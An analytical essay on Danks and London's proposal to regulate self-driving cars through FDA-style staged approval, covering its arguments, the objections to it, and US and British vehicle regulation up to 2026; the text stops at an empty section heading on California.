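# Danks and London's "Regulating Autonomous Systems: Beyond Standards" and the Case for Staged Approval

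## The vehicle rules of 2016 and the argument against fixed standards

*Regulating Autonomous Systems: Beyond Standards* is a four-page opinion article by David Danks and Alex John London, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University. *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for artificial intelligence researchers, published it in its first issue of 2017. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions, or takes its own actions, without human supervision or control. Danks and London asked how a government could assure the public that such a system is safe, using the self-driving car as an example. They argued that fixed technical standards, on which American vehicle safety rested, could not provide this assurance. They proposed replacing them with approval in stages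 and continued monitoring, much as the US Food and Drug Administration handles new drugs.

Danks headed the university's philosophy department at the time, and London directed its Center for Ethics and Policy. In the university's announcement, *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue* (Rea 2017), London said that Americans keep their roads safe by regulating the mechanical systems of vehicles and licensing drivers, but "when cars drive themselves we have no comparable system" for evaluating the driving. A year later, London and Danks explained their reasoning at greater length in a conference paper, *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), and credited the argument to their 2017 article. The individual steps of the argument come from the conference paper because the announcement gives little more than the conclusion.

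### One rule for the vehicle, another for the driver

The federal half of the system is based on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under that law, the Department of Transportation's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These are performance standards, which set a measurable result that a product must achieve under specified test conditions. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) uses the example of brakes, for which the metric is stopping distance and the threshold might be a maximum of 300 feet.

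Manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet every applicable standard, a system known as self-certification, and no official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA checks afterwards, buying cars from ordinary dealerships so that it tests what customers get and not a specially built prototype. It cannot test every model against every standard each year, so it chooses by risk, using factors such as the injuries linked to a standard, a model's market share and past failures. It can also use recalls to address dangerous defects that no standard covers. NHTSA says the system has worked well and that serious non-compliance is rare.

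The states regulate drivers. A licence test covers the rules of the road and a short drive, and Danks and London point out that the examiner assumes a person who can manage a simple course can cope with arbitrary roads. This assumption is tolerable for people, since anyone old enough to take the test has spent years learning to tell a child from a litter bin, or a police officer's signal from a friendly wave. Examiners could not assume the same of software, because a car might drive the course perfectly and fail on the next street.

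A self-driving car therefore needed two kinds of approval but could get only one. NHTSA acknowledged in 2016 that there was no specific federal legal barrier to selling such a car if it had a conventional design and met the existing standards. A carmaker could certify the brakes and airbags and sell the car with driving software that no federal official had examined. The agency expected that, as equipment took over the driving, its work would include something like the "licensing" of a non-human driver, but it did not yet have a test for this.

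### The federal policy of September 2016

The Department of Transportation issued its policy on 20 September 2016 as non-binding guidance. It asked manufacturers to report voluntarily on 15 areas of safety, from cybersecurity to the conditions in which a car was meant to drive itself. It urged the states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government. The last part of the policy discussed powers that NHTSA might need in future.

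London and Danks quote a passage in which NHTSA wrote that, to keep pace with the technology, it would have to research new performance metrics, set minimum or maximum thresholds for them, develop test procedures and equipment, and then put all of this into new federal standards through formal rulemaking. They comment that the new tests would be more sophisticated than a braking test but of the same type, with "Go/No Go metrics, fixed contexts, and acceptable tolerances on performance".

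The quotation is accurate but selective, because NHTSA discussed pre-market approval at some length a few pages later. In the full version, nobody could make or sell a highly automated vehicle until the agency had assessed and approved it. The assessment would include aspects of performance that no standard covered. NHTSA looked at how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new airliners, which typically takes three to five years; the Boeing 787 took eight years and about 200,000 hours of staff time. It also considered a hybrid, in which manufacturers would still certify whatever the standards covered and the agency would approve the rest.

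Another option, expanding exemptions from the standards, was even closer to what Danks and London later proposed. The law allowed NHTSA to exempt 2,500 vehicles a year, for two years at a time. The agency raised the possibility of exempting 5,000 a year for five years, or of gradually expanding a manufacturer's exemptions, with data sharing as a condition.

NHTSA neither advocated nor opposed any of these, and noted that pre-market approval would need a new statute. The law firm Dykema called the discussion a potential deviation from self-certification in an alert published the next day, *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016). When it announced the policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation conceded that standards can take many years to develop and usually come into force only after a technology has spread through the market. It presented the policy as a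 move beyond that approach.

The 2018 paper mentions none of this, and Rea's announcement cites the federal effort only as an example of traditional guidelines. Someone who knew the policy only from these two texts would not learn that the department had raised pre-market approval as an option four months before the article came out. Still, Danks and London were right about the direction of policy. Under the hybrid scheme, features would move from approval to self-certification as NHTSA wrote standards for them, so approval would have been a temporary measure. The department expected new standards to be a large part of the eventual regulation, and Danks and London attacked that expectation.

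### From cruise control to the self-driving car

A regulator must know a system's context of operation before writing a performance standard for it. The context is the situation the system is in, such as the road, the weather, the traffic and the behaviour of others, and it determines what the system ought to do. A 300-foot limit on stopping distance, for example, is meaningless without a given speed and road surface. Once the regulator knows the context, it can specify a function and how far performance may stray from the target.

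In an ordinary car, something or someone other than the system being tested ensures that context. London and Danks observe that the other components largely ensure it for a part deep inside the machine, such as an engine module, while the driver ensures it for systems that deal with the road, such as cruise control.

Traditional cruise control holds a fixed speed. A standard for it could limit how many miles per hour the car may drift from that speed on a given slope. The driver continuously judges whether a fixed speed is sensible for the road and traffic. Dynamic (or adaptive) cruise control adjusts the speed without human input, so a standard for it would have to cover more, such as the gap it keeps to a braking car. But the driver still decides whether the road is suitable, switches the system on and watches it as conditions change. The regulator can write both standards for suitable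 roads because a driver is there to make sure the systems are used only on those roads.

A self-driving car might come to roadworks where a worker is waving traffic into the oncoming lane. Even if the car holds its speed, keeps its gap and stays in its lane perfectly, all of these may be the wrong things to do. It first has to recognise that the ordinary rules of the lane no longer apply, and then choose behaviour that fits. For London and Danks, autonomy differs from mere automation because the system itself identifies the context, and people build such systems precisely for situations that nobody can specify in advance. Regulators therefore lack the specified context they need to write a standard. London and Danks conclude that no existing standard measures a vehicle's ability to identify contexts, and that "it is not even clear that such standards are possible".

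The federal policy gives the first half of this argument some independent support. NHTSA used a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0 (the human does everything) to Level 5 (the system can drive wherever and whenever a human could). The agency drew its main line between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for monitoring the driving environment passes from the human to the system. It wrote that below this line, nobody can ensure that the automation is robust without an engaged and vigilant driver, which matches the point about cruise control.

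In 2018 Danks and London added a list of seven uncertainties about context. Four concern the world outside the car: whether the situations a given vehicle will meet form a closed set or an open one, whether each situation has features that reliably identify it, whether those features stay the same when traffic or pedestrians behave differently, and whether they mean the same thing in another environment. The other three concern the vehicle: whether its sensors can detect the relevant features in all conditions, how reliably it behaves properly once it has classified the situation, and how quickly and safely it recovers if that classification is wrong.

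Danks and London hold that a traditional standard presupposes favourable answers to all seven questions, which seems too strong. The usual test measures whether a vehicle behaves properly in a known situation, and it does presuppose favourable answers to most of the other questions. But engineers could measure the range at which a sensor detects a pedestrian in fog, or the time a car needs to correct a mistake, and set a threshold for either. The questions about the vehicle therefore look like candidates for new standards, while the questions about the world cast doubt on the whole method. Danks and London say that their list is not exhaustive and that they do not think the questions are insurmountable.

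### How much the argument rules out

The phrase "Beyond Standards" in the title of the 2017 article does not mean doing without standards. In the 2018 scheme, the regulator still sets what London and Danks call "context-sensitive benchmarks", which might be a certain number of driving hours without human intervention in a particular context, or a tolerable accident rate. The regulator would approve a vehicle only for the contexts in which it had reached them. Such benchmarks are metrics with thresholds, but London and Danks reject the use of a single pass/fail test, in fixed conditions, to decide approval for every road.

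Any certifying authority would probably need standards of some kind. The roboticist Alan Winfield, writing in the same month as the announcement, also wanted autonomous systems to be introduced more slowly and cautiously. In *Part 1* of a series on the subject, Winfield (2017) called the safety of learning systems "hard but not intractable" and suggested a law against running a driverless car without a certified autopilot. He added that such certification would itself require standards.

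The argument also does not apply to process standards, which are rules for how a company designs and checks its product. NHTSA pointed manufacturers to one of these, ISO 26262, which covers unreasonable risks from electrical and electronic failures. An auditor can apply it without knowing what the car will encounter on the road. For the same reason, it helps little when all the parts work but the car mistakes roadworks for an open lane.

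A performance standard could cover the recognition of contexts itself, in a piecemeal way. The policy lists 28 "behavioral competencies", adapted from work at California PATH, a research programme of the University of California. They include responding to work zones, following a police officer who overrides the traffic lights, and responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. A tester can stage any of these on a closed course and see whether the car gets it right. So the doubt about whether such standards are possible goes too far, at least for situations that someone has thought of. The difficulty is with situations that no one has thought of, and California PATH described its own list as "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for public operation.

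NHTSA recognized a second weakness in staged tests. If the dummy pedestrians always appear at the same places in the same order, a manufacturer can program the car to slow down at those places, and the test no longer measures perception. The agency therefore wanted to vary its tests. But the Act of 1966 requires standards to be "objective", and a federal appeals court held in 1972 that a test must give identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated. Nobody can exactly duplicate the conditions on a busy street. NHTSA believed that it already had the authority to vary its procedures, but suggested that Congress confirm it. On this point, the phrase "fixed contexts" fits the 1972 case law better than the department's thinking in 2016.

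A regulator could draw test situations at random from a large stock and require the car to handle a high proportion of them. This would be a performance standard that tests recognition and is hard for manufacturers to game. But the regulator has to choose the situations in the stock, and a pass rate of 99.9 percent is informative about real roads only to the extent that the stock resembles them. If the situations on real roads form an open set, nobody can check the resemblance in advance. So a regulator can write a standard for context recognition, but cannot know from the standard alone that a car that meets it is safe enough. Danks and London's argument is stronger in this form than in its original one.

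The remaining option is to restrict where the car drives. The policy asked each manufacturer to define an operational design domain, the set of road types, areas, speeds, weather and light in which the system is designed to work. A car outside its domain should reach a safe condition, for instance by stopping clear of traffic. If the domain is narrow enough, the regulator seems to have a defined context again.

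London and Danks accept part of this. They describe a delivery truck that runs only between a freight terminal and a few depots, on controlled roads, and an identical truck that must reach any address in a city. They allow that the full range of contexts may be easier to discover for the first truck. Yet even that truck will meet closed roads and detours. The domain as NHTSA defined it is also coarser than a context as London and Danks use the term. "A dry urban street below 30 miles per hour" fits NHTSA's definition but doesn't specify whether a worker is waving traffic into the wrong lane. NHTSA expected the car to deal with emergency vehicles and temporary work zones inside its domain. A car that must stop when it leaves its domain also has to notice that it has left, which is one more context to identify.

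The argument against fixed standards is therefore weak for a shuttle on a fixed private route and strong for a car meant to go anywhere. Most commercial projects fall somewhere in between. The 2018 paper likewise concludes that current regulation fails "to the extent that" vehicles operate outside clear, well-defined contexts.

Replacing self-certification with government approval would not solve the problem. NHTSA warned that in the early years it would have no objective metrics or test procedures for most of what a self-driving car does, and would have to rely on engineering judgment. European authorities did approve new models before sale, but they checked only the aspects of performance that existing regulations covered. An official who approves a car using the same tests as the manufacturer knows no more than the manufacturer about how it will handle unforeseen situations. Someone has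 to learn about those situations, and much of that learning can happen only on real roads, with a car whose safety is still uncertain.

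## The staged approval proposal of 2017 and 2018 and the objections to it

Medicine faces the same difficulty. Laboratory work cannot show everything a drug will do in a patient, so people have to take it before anyone is sure it is safe. American regulators deal with this by letting more people take the drug as the evidence for it grows. Danks and London wanted regulators to do the same with autonomous cars.

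### How a drug reaches the American market

A developer begins with laboratory and animal tests, which answer basic questions about safety, as the FDA explains in *The Drug Development Process*. Before testing the drug in people, the developer must send the agency the results and a plan for the trials. The FDA then has 30 days to review them. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the plan would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, but it rarely does.

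Trials in people come in three phases. The agency gives these typical figures in *Step 3* of its guide for patients:

| Phase | People | Length | Purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for an effect and more side effects | About 33% |
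| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit in a specific population and catch rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column together suggests that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The FDA long expected two controlled trials before approval. In February 2026, its leaders changed the default to one controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*.

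The approval covers particular uses, and the company may not advertise any others. The company generally has to go back to the agency before changing the formulation, labelling or dosage strength. The FDA acknowledges in *Step 5* of the same guide that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval, so it keeps collecting reports of problems from companies, health workers and the public, and it can add warnings or take stronger measures.

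### From the drug to the ensemble

The 2017 article applied this sequence to autonomous cars fairly directly. In Rea's account, it starts with "pre-clinical trials" in simulation, where the car drives through varied landscapes and climates and engineers learn how it makes decisions. If the car performs acceptably, it moves to a limited set of real roads with trained human "co-pilots", a stage that corresponds to the first studies in people. If it succeeds there, it moves to monitored testing under permits, and the regulator eases the restrictions as the car meets its performance goals.

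The 2018 paper keeps this order and adds an account of what the regulator approves. London had worked out the idea earlier, for medicine, with the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman. In *The Structure of Clinical Translation* (2015), they argue that the main product of drug research is information. A drug on its own is inert or toxic. It becomes a treatment only when doctors know the dose, the timing, the patients likely to benefit and the side effects to watch for. Kimmelman and London call the drug and this information together an "intervention ensemble", and point out that an FDA label describes the whole ensemble, not just the drug. Trials have to find the best value for each element and its boundaries, such as the latest point in a disease at which the drug still helps.

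Their main example is the cancer drug sunitinib, which Pfizer tested against many types of tumour. It gained approval for three but failed in breast and colorectal cancer, even though the laboratory evidence for both had looked strong. The same molecule was part of a different ensemble for each cancer.

London and Danks apply this to vehicles. Their ensemble consists of the hardware, the software, and the models and constraints. The models and constraints specify the environments in which the vehicle should work, how much conditions there may vary, and what it should do in each context it recognises.

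On this definition, their two identical delivery trucks, one kept to its depot routes and the other sent anywhere in a city, are different ensembles. A company with approval for the depot truck would therefore need a second approval to send it into the city, even if the code had not changed. Some of the earlier evidence should carry over, such as tests of how well the sensors work in rain, but the depot trials would reveal little about how the truck handles double-parked cars or children playing in the street.

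### Three stages of testing

Early-phase testing uses simulation and closed courses to settle on an ensemble and find out where it fails. Engineers systematically change the conditions until performance starts to degrade, and build a model that predicts which variations will degrade it. For the depot truck, they would have to consider a closed road. If the truck can't find another way to the same depot, the company must restrict its use to times when it won't need to. London and Danks insist on tests at this stage because they do not trust developers to identify the relevant contexts by reasoning alone.

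The stage ends when the developers believe that the vehicle can identify and handle the contexts they anticipate. By then they should also be able to give the regulator full information about the ensemble, including the assumptions behind it. This process is looser than the medical model, in which the FDA reviews the plan before the first volunteer takes the drug. London and Danks do not describe a comparable review before the first drive on a public road, though their regulator would have the power to restrict deployment.

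Transitional testing moves the vehicle into real settings under close monitoring, beginning in ideal conditions and progressing to harder ones. The city truck might start on quiet streets in dry weather and work up to rush hour, snow and roadworks. The developers check whether the vehicle can handle the contexts they expected and look for any they missed. When it fails, they recreate the situation in many variations to test whether a repair works.

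London and Danks stress that transitional testing means more than putting cars on the road and recording what happens. The regulator needs evidence from a whole range of situations, so somebody has to design tests that put the car into them. London and Danks call a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" because it leaves out where the car drove. A car could cover that distance by making 100,000 trips along the same twenty miles of dry highway, though they concede that so many miles probably include several contexts. Transitional testing ends when the developers believe, and the regulator agrees, that the vehicle can operate independently in its designated space.

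Confirmatory testing then checks this judgement in ordinary conditions and measures the vehicle's reliability over an adequate period. Trained engineers supervise at first. They log every intervention and trace its cause, and the vehicle often goes back for more testing after a repair.

London and Danks do not say what would end the confirmatory stage, or say clearly when sales could begin. In medicine, confirmatory trials come before approval, but they compare their confirmatory stage to the period when doctors already prescribe a drug and the manufacturer monitors it. One benchmark they suggest for approval is a number of driving hours without human intervention, which a company could collect only with a supervisor in the vehicle. The most natural reading is that sales begin partway through the stage, once supervised driving has gone well enough, and that monitoring continues afterwards.

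### The proposed regulator

The scheme needs an agency like the FDA that would keep a vehicle off the market until it met the benchmarks, monitor it after approval, and order changes to vehicles already in use. The agency could also compel a company to disclose all data about an ensemble, from design through testing. London and Danks want the regulator to know how a vehicle passes a test, and not only that it passes, which is all the government needs to know under self-certification. Knowing how it passes is the basis for predicting what it will do outside the test.

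A fatal crash in May 2016 shows why access to data matters. Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on its Autopilot software, drove into a truck that was crossing the highway. Jack Stilgoe, a lecturer at University College London, recounts the investigation in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in spring 2018. Tesla cooperated with the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators established that the car had not detected the truck, but not why. With the power to compel data, investigators would not have depended on Tesla's goodwill. They still might not have learned why the car failed to detect the truck, because a company can't hand over an explanation that its software never recorded.

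London and Danks also hope the agency would become a "trusted partner" of the industry. It would pass on lessons that competitors would not share with each other, and might build simulations for all of them to use, but it would have to keep proprietary information confidential. They do not explain how it would pass on lessons while protecting that information, although sharing the test scenarios but not the designs seems workable.

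### The cost of delay

Critics had argued against approval before the 2017 article appeared. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, responded to the federal policy of 2016 with *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety*, published the same year. The Forum put the cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.5 billion and reported that medical devices took four years longer to win approval in the United States than in Europe. It preferred self-certification, backed by NHTSA's existing enforcement powers and by lawsuits. It cited Google's 2.2 million miles of test driving as a sign of how fast the companies were learning, though London and Danks would soon discount figures of this kind.

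Stilgoe's article recommended Danks and London's proposal and credited them by name. As the article went to press, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Ronald Bailey then criticized Stilgoe for the proposal in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, in a piece called "Regulating Self-Driving Cars Like Pharmaceuticals Is a Really Stupid Idea." Bailey treated the idea as Stilgoe's and did not mention Danks or London.

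Bailey argues that federal regulation would most likely kill more people than it saved, by delaying safer cars, and that the existing liability system could deal with accidents. Bailey's historical evidence comes from a 1914 trade magazine, which estimated that motor vehicles made up two-thirds of the traffic in New York State. In New York City they had killed 302 people the year before, and horses 170. On those figures, cars had twice the traffic of horses and about 1.8 times the deaths, which made them roughly a tenth safer per mile. Bailey admits that the numbers are not conclusive, but still concludes that "conventional cars didn't need federal regulation". Congress introduced federal regulation of car safety in 1966. Stilgoe notes that American road deaths peaked in the 1970s at more than 50,000 a year, and attributes the later decline partly to pressure from safety campaigners.

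London and Danks accept that testing and disclosure would slow some development, but they reply that society accepts slower development of drugs because buyers cannot judge the product for themselves and the failures injure or kill people. An unreliable phone loses customers, which pushes its maker to improve it, but with a car that pressure would come after people had been hurt. They conclude that the benefits more than outweigh the marginal loss of speed. This is a judgement, since they estimate neither the benefits nor the loss.

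Danks and London make a better reply in passing when they note that the real-world data needed to judge the promised benefits did not yet exist. Bailey's argument assumes that the new cars are safer. If they are not, each month of delay saves lives instead of losing them. In 2018 nobody knew whether they were safer, and testing was the way to find out. Danks added in an interview for Jalopnik's *Ethics Experts Want Self-Driving Cars Approved Like New Drugs* that a series of early accidents could set the technology back.

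William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, developed this reply in *Autonomous Vehicles, COVID Vaccines & The Narrative of Exceptions* (JURIST, 2021). Critics had blamed the FDA for taking months to fully approve a Covid vaccine while about 1,000 Americans a day were dying. Widen allowed that this criticism might be fair if the delay was mere red tape, since the agency already had trial results and its acting head had vouched for the vaccines. Self-driving cars had no agreed safety standard at the time, so there was no comparable evidence to act on. There were also proven ways to reduce road deaths without them, such as lower speed limits.

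The vaccine case also lends the delay objection some support, though. It suggests that an agency can keep deliberating after the main question has been answered, and a confirmatory stage with no exit condition makes that more likely. So the objection has force against open-ended testing, but not against testing as such. Kimmelman and London warn that in medicine, prolonged exploration uses up resources and postpones the decisive trials. Staged permission also weakens the objection, because a company can start work in easier settings before it has approval for the hardest one. The depot truck, for example, can carry parcels for years while its city version is still in trials.

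Liability is a weaker substitute for approval than Bailey suggests. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but it does not show beforehand whether the company has been careful enough. A court would also face the same gap in the data that the investigators of Brown's death faced.

### People who never agreed to take part

Volunteers in a drug trial can give informed consent, but nobody asked Herzberg to take part in Uber's test. London and Danks raise this problem themselves, citing the engineer Melissa Cummings, and call it a legitimate ethical concern. They answer that some experimenting on public roads is unavoidable because simulation can never reveal everything, so it is best to admit that it is an experiment and give a regulator the power to adjust or halt it. They claim only that this "somewhat mitigates" the problem and improves on the existing system.

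That modest claim seems right. A carmaker in 2018 could already experiment on the public, in some states with few conditions. But the power to stop an experiment is not consent, and London and Danks could have borrowed more from medicine in their 2018 paper. One safeguard is clinical equipoise, which London and Kimmelman (2015) discuss in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*. A randomised trial should go ahead only while experts are uncertain which treatment is better, so that patients who join can count on competent care. London and Danks do not set the equivalent condition for cars, which would be to admit a vehicle to public roads only if informed experts thought that, with its safety driver, it might well be as safe as an ordinary car.

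Another possible substitute is collective consent. Stilgoe wants the public to discuss what the cars are for, and says a regulator would have to ask "Safe enough for what?" as well as whether they are safe. London and Danks provide for public engagement when the agency sets its benchmarks. This gives people some say over the acceptable risk, but not over whether the trial takes place on their own streets.

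Drugs and autonomous vehicles also differ in who bears the risk. A cancer patient may accept severe side effects for a chance of recovery, and the FDA tolerates more uncertainty about a drug's effectiveness when the disease is life-threatening. The same person bears the risk and stands to benefit. A pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery truck hasn't consented to the risk and bears it for the sake of somebody else's parcel. A vehicle regulator therefore can't simply weigh total benefits against total harms, as a doctor might for one patient. It would need a separate limit on the danger to people outside the vehicle.

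### Capture and politics

London and Danks spend one paragraph on whether anyone would create such an agency. They expect resistance because the benefits would be spread thinly over a large public, while the costs would fall on a few developers. They also mention "natural worries" about regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the industry it oversees. They don't answer either problem, and they present the scheme, which they derive from first principles, as a target for debate.

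Danks conceded to Jalopnik in 2017 that lawmakers and companies did not prefer a "more dynamic but more intrusive" process. Congress was then considering a bill that would have raised the number of test cars allowed from 2,500 to 100,000.

A paper about what regulation ought to look like can fairly leave politics aside, but capture is harder to leave out because some features of the design make it more likely. The agency would rely mostly on the companies' own data, much of which outsiders could not check because it would be confidential. It would also act as the industry's partner in improving the technology. Bailey calls the government's record in assessing technology "spotty", and even Stilgoe thinks that governments have let the necessary skills atrophy. London and Danks compare existing regulation, with all its faults, to an agency that works as intended. Their case would be stronger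 if they had added protections such as independent testing or publication of the results.

### Where cars differ from drugs

In a controlled drug trial, researchers compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not, usually assigning them at random. None of the three stages for vehicles includes a control group. London and Danks suggest a tolerable accident rate as a benchmark without specifying a comparison. Human drivers are the obvious choice, but they drive on all kinds of roads and in all weather, while a company can choose easy streets for its trial.

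Drug regulators know this problem from trials that use patients outside the study as the control group. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), the FDA warned in draft guidance in June 2026 that such designs often have a high potential for bias. The FDA can still accept them if the normal course of the disease is well known, the two groups are similar, researchers measure outcomes in comparable ways, and the effect is too large for bias alone to explain. A fair test of a self-driving car would need the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. It would also need to count crashes the same way for both, which is difficult when a test car records every scrape and many drivers report only serious crashes. A taxi company could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning trips to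 automated and human-driven cars, but deaths are so rare that even a large fleet would need a long time to show a difference in death rates.

Drugs also have a gatekeeper that cars lack. London and Danks note that trained doctors decide who receives a drug, and they want "informed users" to direct the early use of vehicles. But once a car is on sale, most of its passengers will know nothing about the limits of its ensemble. Even with drugs, Kimmelman and London cite an estimate that doctors prescribe half of all cancer drugs for uses outside the label. A car's software, by contrast, can prevent it from leaving an approved area, though it can enforce a boundary on a map much more easily than one between contexts.

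The analogy with drug approval is weakest for software updates. A tablet made ten years after approval contains the same substance as the first one, so evidence keeps accumulating. A car's software may change every few weeks, and test results for the old version do not automatically apply to the new one. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any feature of the ensemble changes, including the code. The American Action Forum had already objected to putting every iteration through "the regulatory gauntlet", and on this point it was right. If the agency had to repeat the full process each time, cars with a known fault would stay on the road while the repair waited for approval.

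The FDA avoids this by requiring approval only for significant changes. London and Danks say that a repair will "often" need more road testing but give no rule for deciding when. An agency could run every update through its simulations and require new road tests only if the car behaved differently or the company wanted wider permission. This would work only if the simulations caught the side effects of small changes. Danks later worked on dynamic certification, a version of the scheme in which a system's permitted uses are routinely revised.

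## How self-driving cars came to be regulated, 2017 to 2026

By late 2026 both the United States and Britain had rules that resembled parts of what Danks and London proposed, but neither had created an agency to approve self-driving cars the way the FDA approves drugs.

| Proposed feature | US federal rules | California | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | None for driving software | Permit from the state | Authorisation by the transport secretary |
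| Stages | Only for cars exempted from a standard | Three separate permits | None in the main scheme; separate permits for passenger pilots |
| Limits by context | Only as conditions of an exemption | Car must stay within the domain its maker declares | Authorisation tied to locations and circumstances |
| Compelled data | Crash reports since 2021 | Crash and testing reports | Broad powers to demand information |
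| Power to withdraw | Recall, or revoking an exemption | Suspending or revoking a permit | Suspending or withdrawing authorisation |

The resemblance is not evidence of the article's influence. NHTSA had suggested expandable exemptions in its 2016 policy, before the article appeared, and the British Act grew out of a review that the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies, completed in 2022.

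### From voluntary guidance to crash reports

In September 2017 NHTSA replaced the 2016 policy with shorter guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, which left out the discussion of pre-market approval. It invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. By March 2026, 33 companies had written one, and 24 of the assessments were public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Congress considered bills to rework the standards for automated vehicles but passed none.

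The first compulsory element came in 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports cover only failures that have already happened. London and Danks wanted a regulator to go further by reviewing design and test data before a system's release and using them to predict failures.

NHTSA also kept its power to force recalls. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, put its cars on the road without any federal official first checking whether they could recognise construction zones. In 2026 it recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through such zones at speed, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports.

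Driverless cars caused similar trouble at emergency scenes. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about cars that had blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, notes that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and not a rare edge case. NHTSA set no standard in the letter, but asked the developers to bring solutions to a meeting.

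### The Zoox exemption

The nearest federal parallel to staged approval applies to a single company. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, so the car cannot meet standards written for human drivers. In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the car on public roads. Zoox could not charge fares and needed separate permission for any additional vehicle. In July 2026 the agency exempted the car from parts of eight standards and allowed commercial service with up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

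NHTSA (2026) attached "Operational Authorizations" to the grant and may expand them as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the conditions. The cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight, and trained remote assistants must be available at all times. Zoox has to disclose major software releases and file monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can change or revoke the authorizations and, if it sees an imminent danger, order the whole fleet to stop.

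This looks a lot like the 2018 proposal, except that NHTSA did not approve the driving itself. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver. NHTSA added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. It could consider whether the car stopped as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but not whether the software braked when it should.

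The oversight also depends on an incidental feature of a vehicle's design. Most driverless taxis still have steering wheels and pedals, so they meet the standards, need no exemption, and are subject to none of these conditions. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards that Zoox's vehicles don't meet. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency expects that afterwards "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". If so, the federal government will lose its only staged controls unless it replaces them. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel.

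### Standards for driving behaviour

In one of those rewrites, NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). This is a sensible use of a performance standard, because it ensures that the car can stop when the software commands it to and leaves the software's braking decisions to a separate set of requirements.

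NHTSA has only begun work on those. According to the Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned rules, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agenda scheduled October 2026 for an advance notice, which asks for comments before a rule is drafted. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants final requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium to help develop them. It announced the consortium in July 2026, so the research could run past Morrison's deadline.

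In form, these are the standards that London and Danks thought might be impossible. Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, which is the go/no-go test they criticised. NHTSA could create such a test by staging a fire scene with cones and flares and failing any car that drives into it.

The worry about unforeseen situations still applies. NHTSA knows to test for fire scenes because cars on public roads have already driven into them. Unlike a braking standard, the plan would address the areas in which a car operates and track safety outcomes for each competency. It would come closer to what London and Danks wanted if NHTSA regularly used those outcomes to revise the tests, but not if the standard stayed fixed for a decade.

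Congress has considered a different approach for commercial vehicles. A House bill would require a "safety case", a documented argument that an automated truck or bus is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the safety case would include the hardware and software, the operating domain, the testing methods and the monitoring in use, which is close to London and Danks's ensemble. The firm judged that congressional efforts had stalled for the time being.

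### A smaller regulator

Any version of the proposal needs experts in government, and NHTSA has been losing staff. It had 554 active employees in January 2026, down 30 percent from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Burnett gave similar figures in *Automotive World*, a drop from 772 to 555.

Full approval might take about as much staff time as the certification of the Boeing 787, which took 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. Ten reviews of that size, each spread over eight years, would occupy about 125 people, more than a fifth of NHTSA's remaining staff.

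Writing standards takes expertise too, and NHTSA was slow at it even before the cuts. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all late.

### California's permits and the end of Cruise

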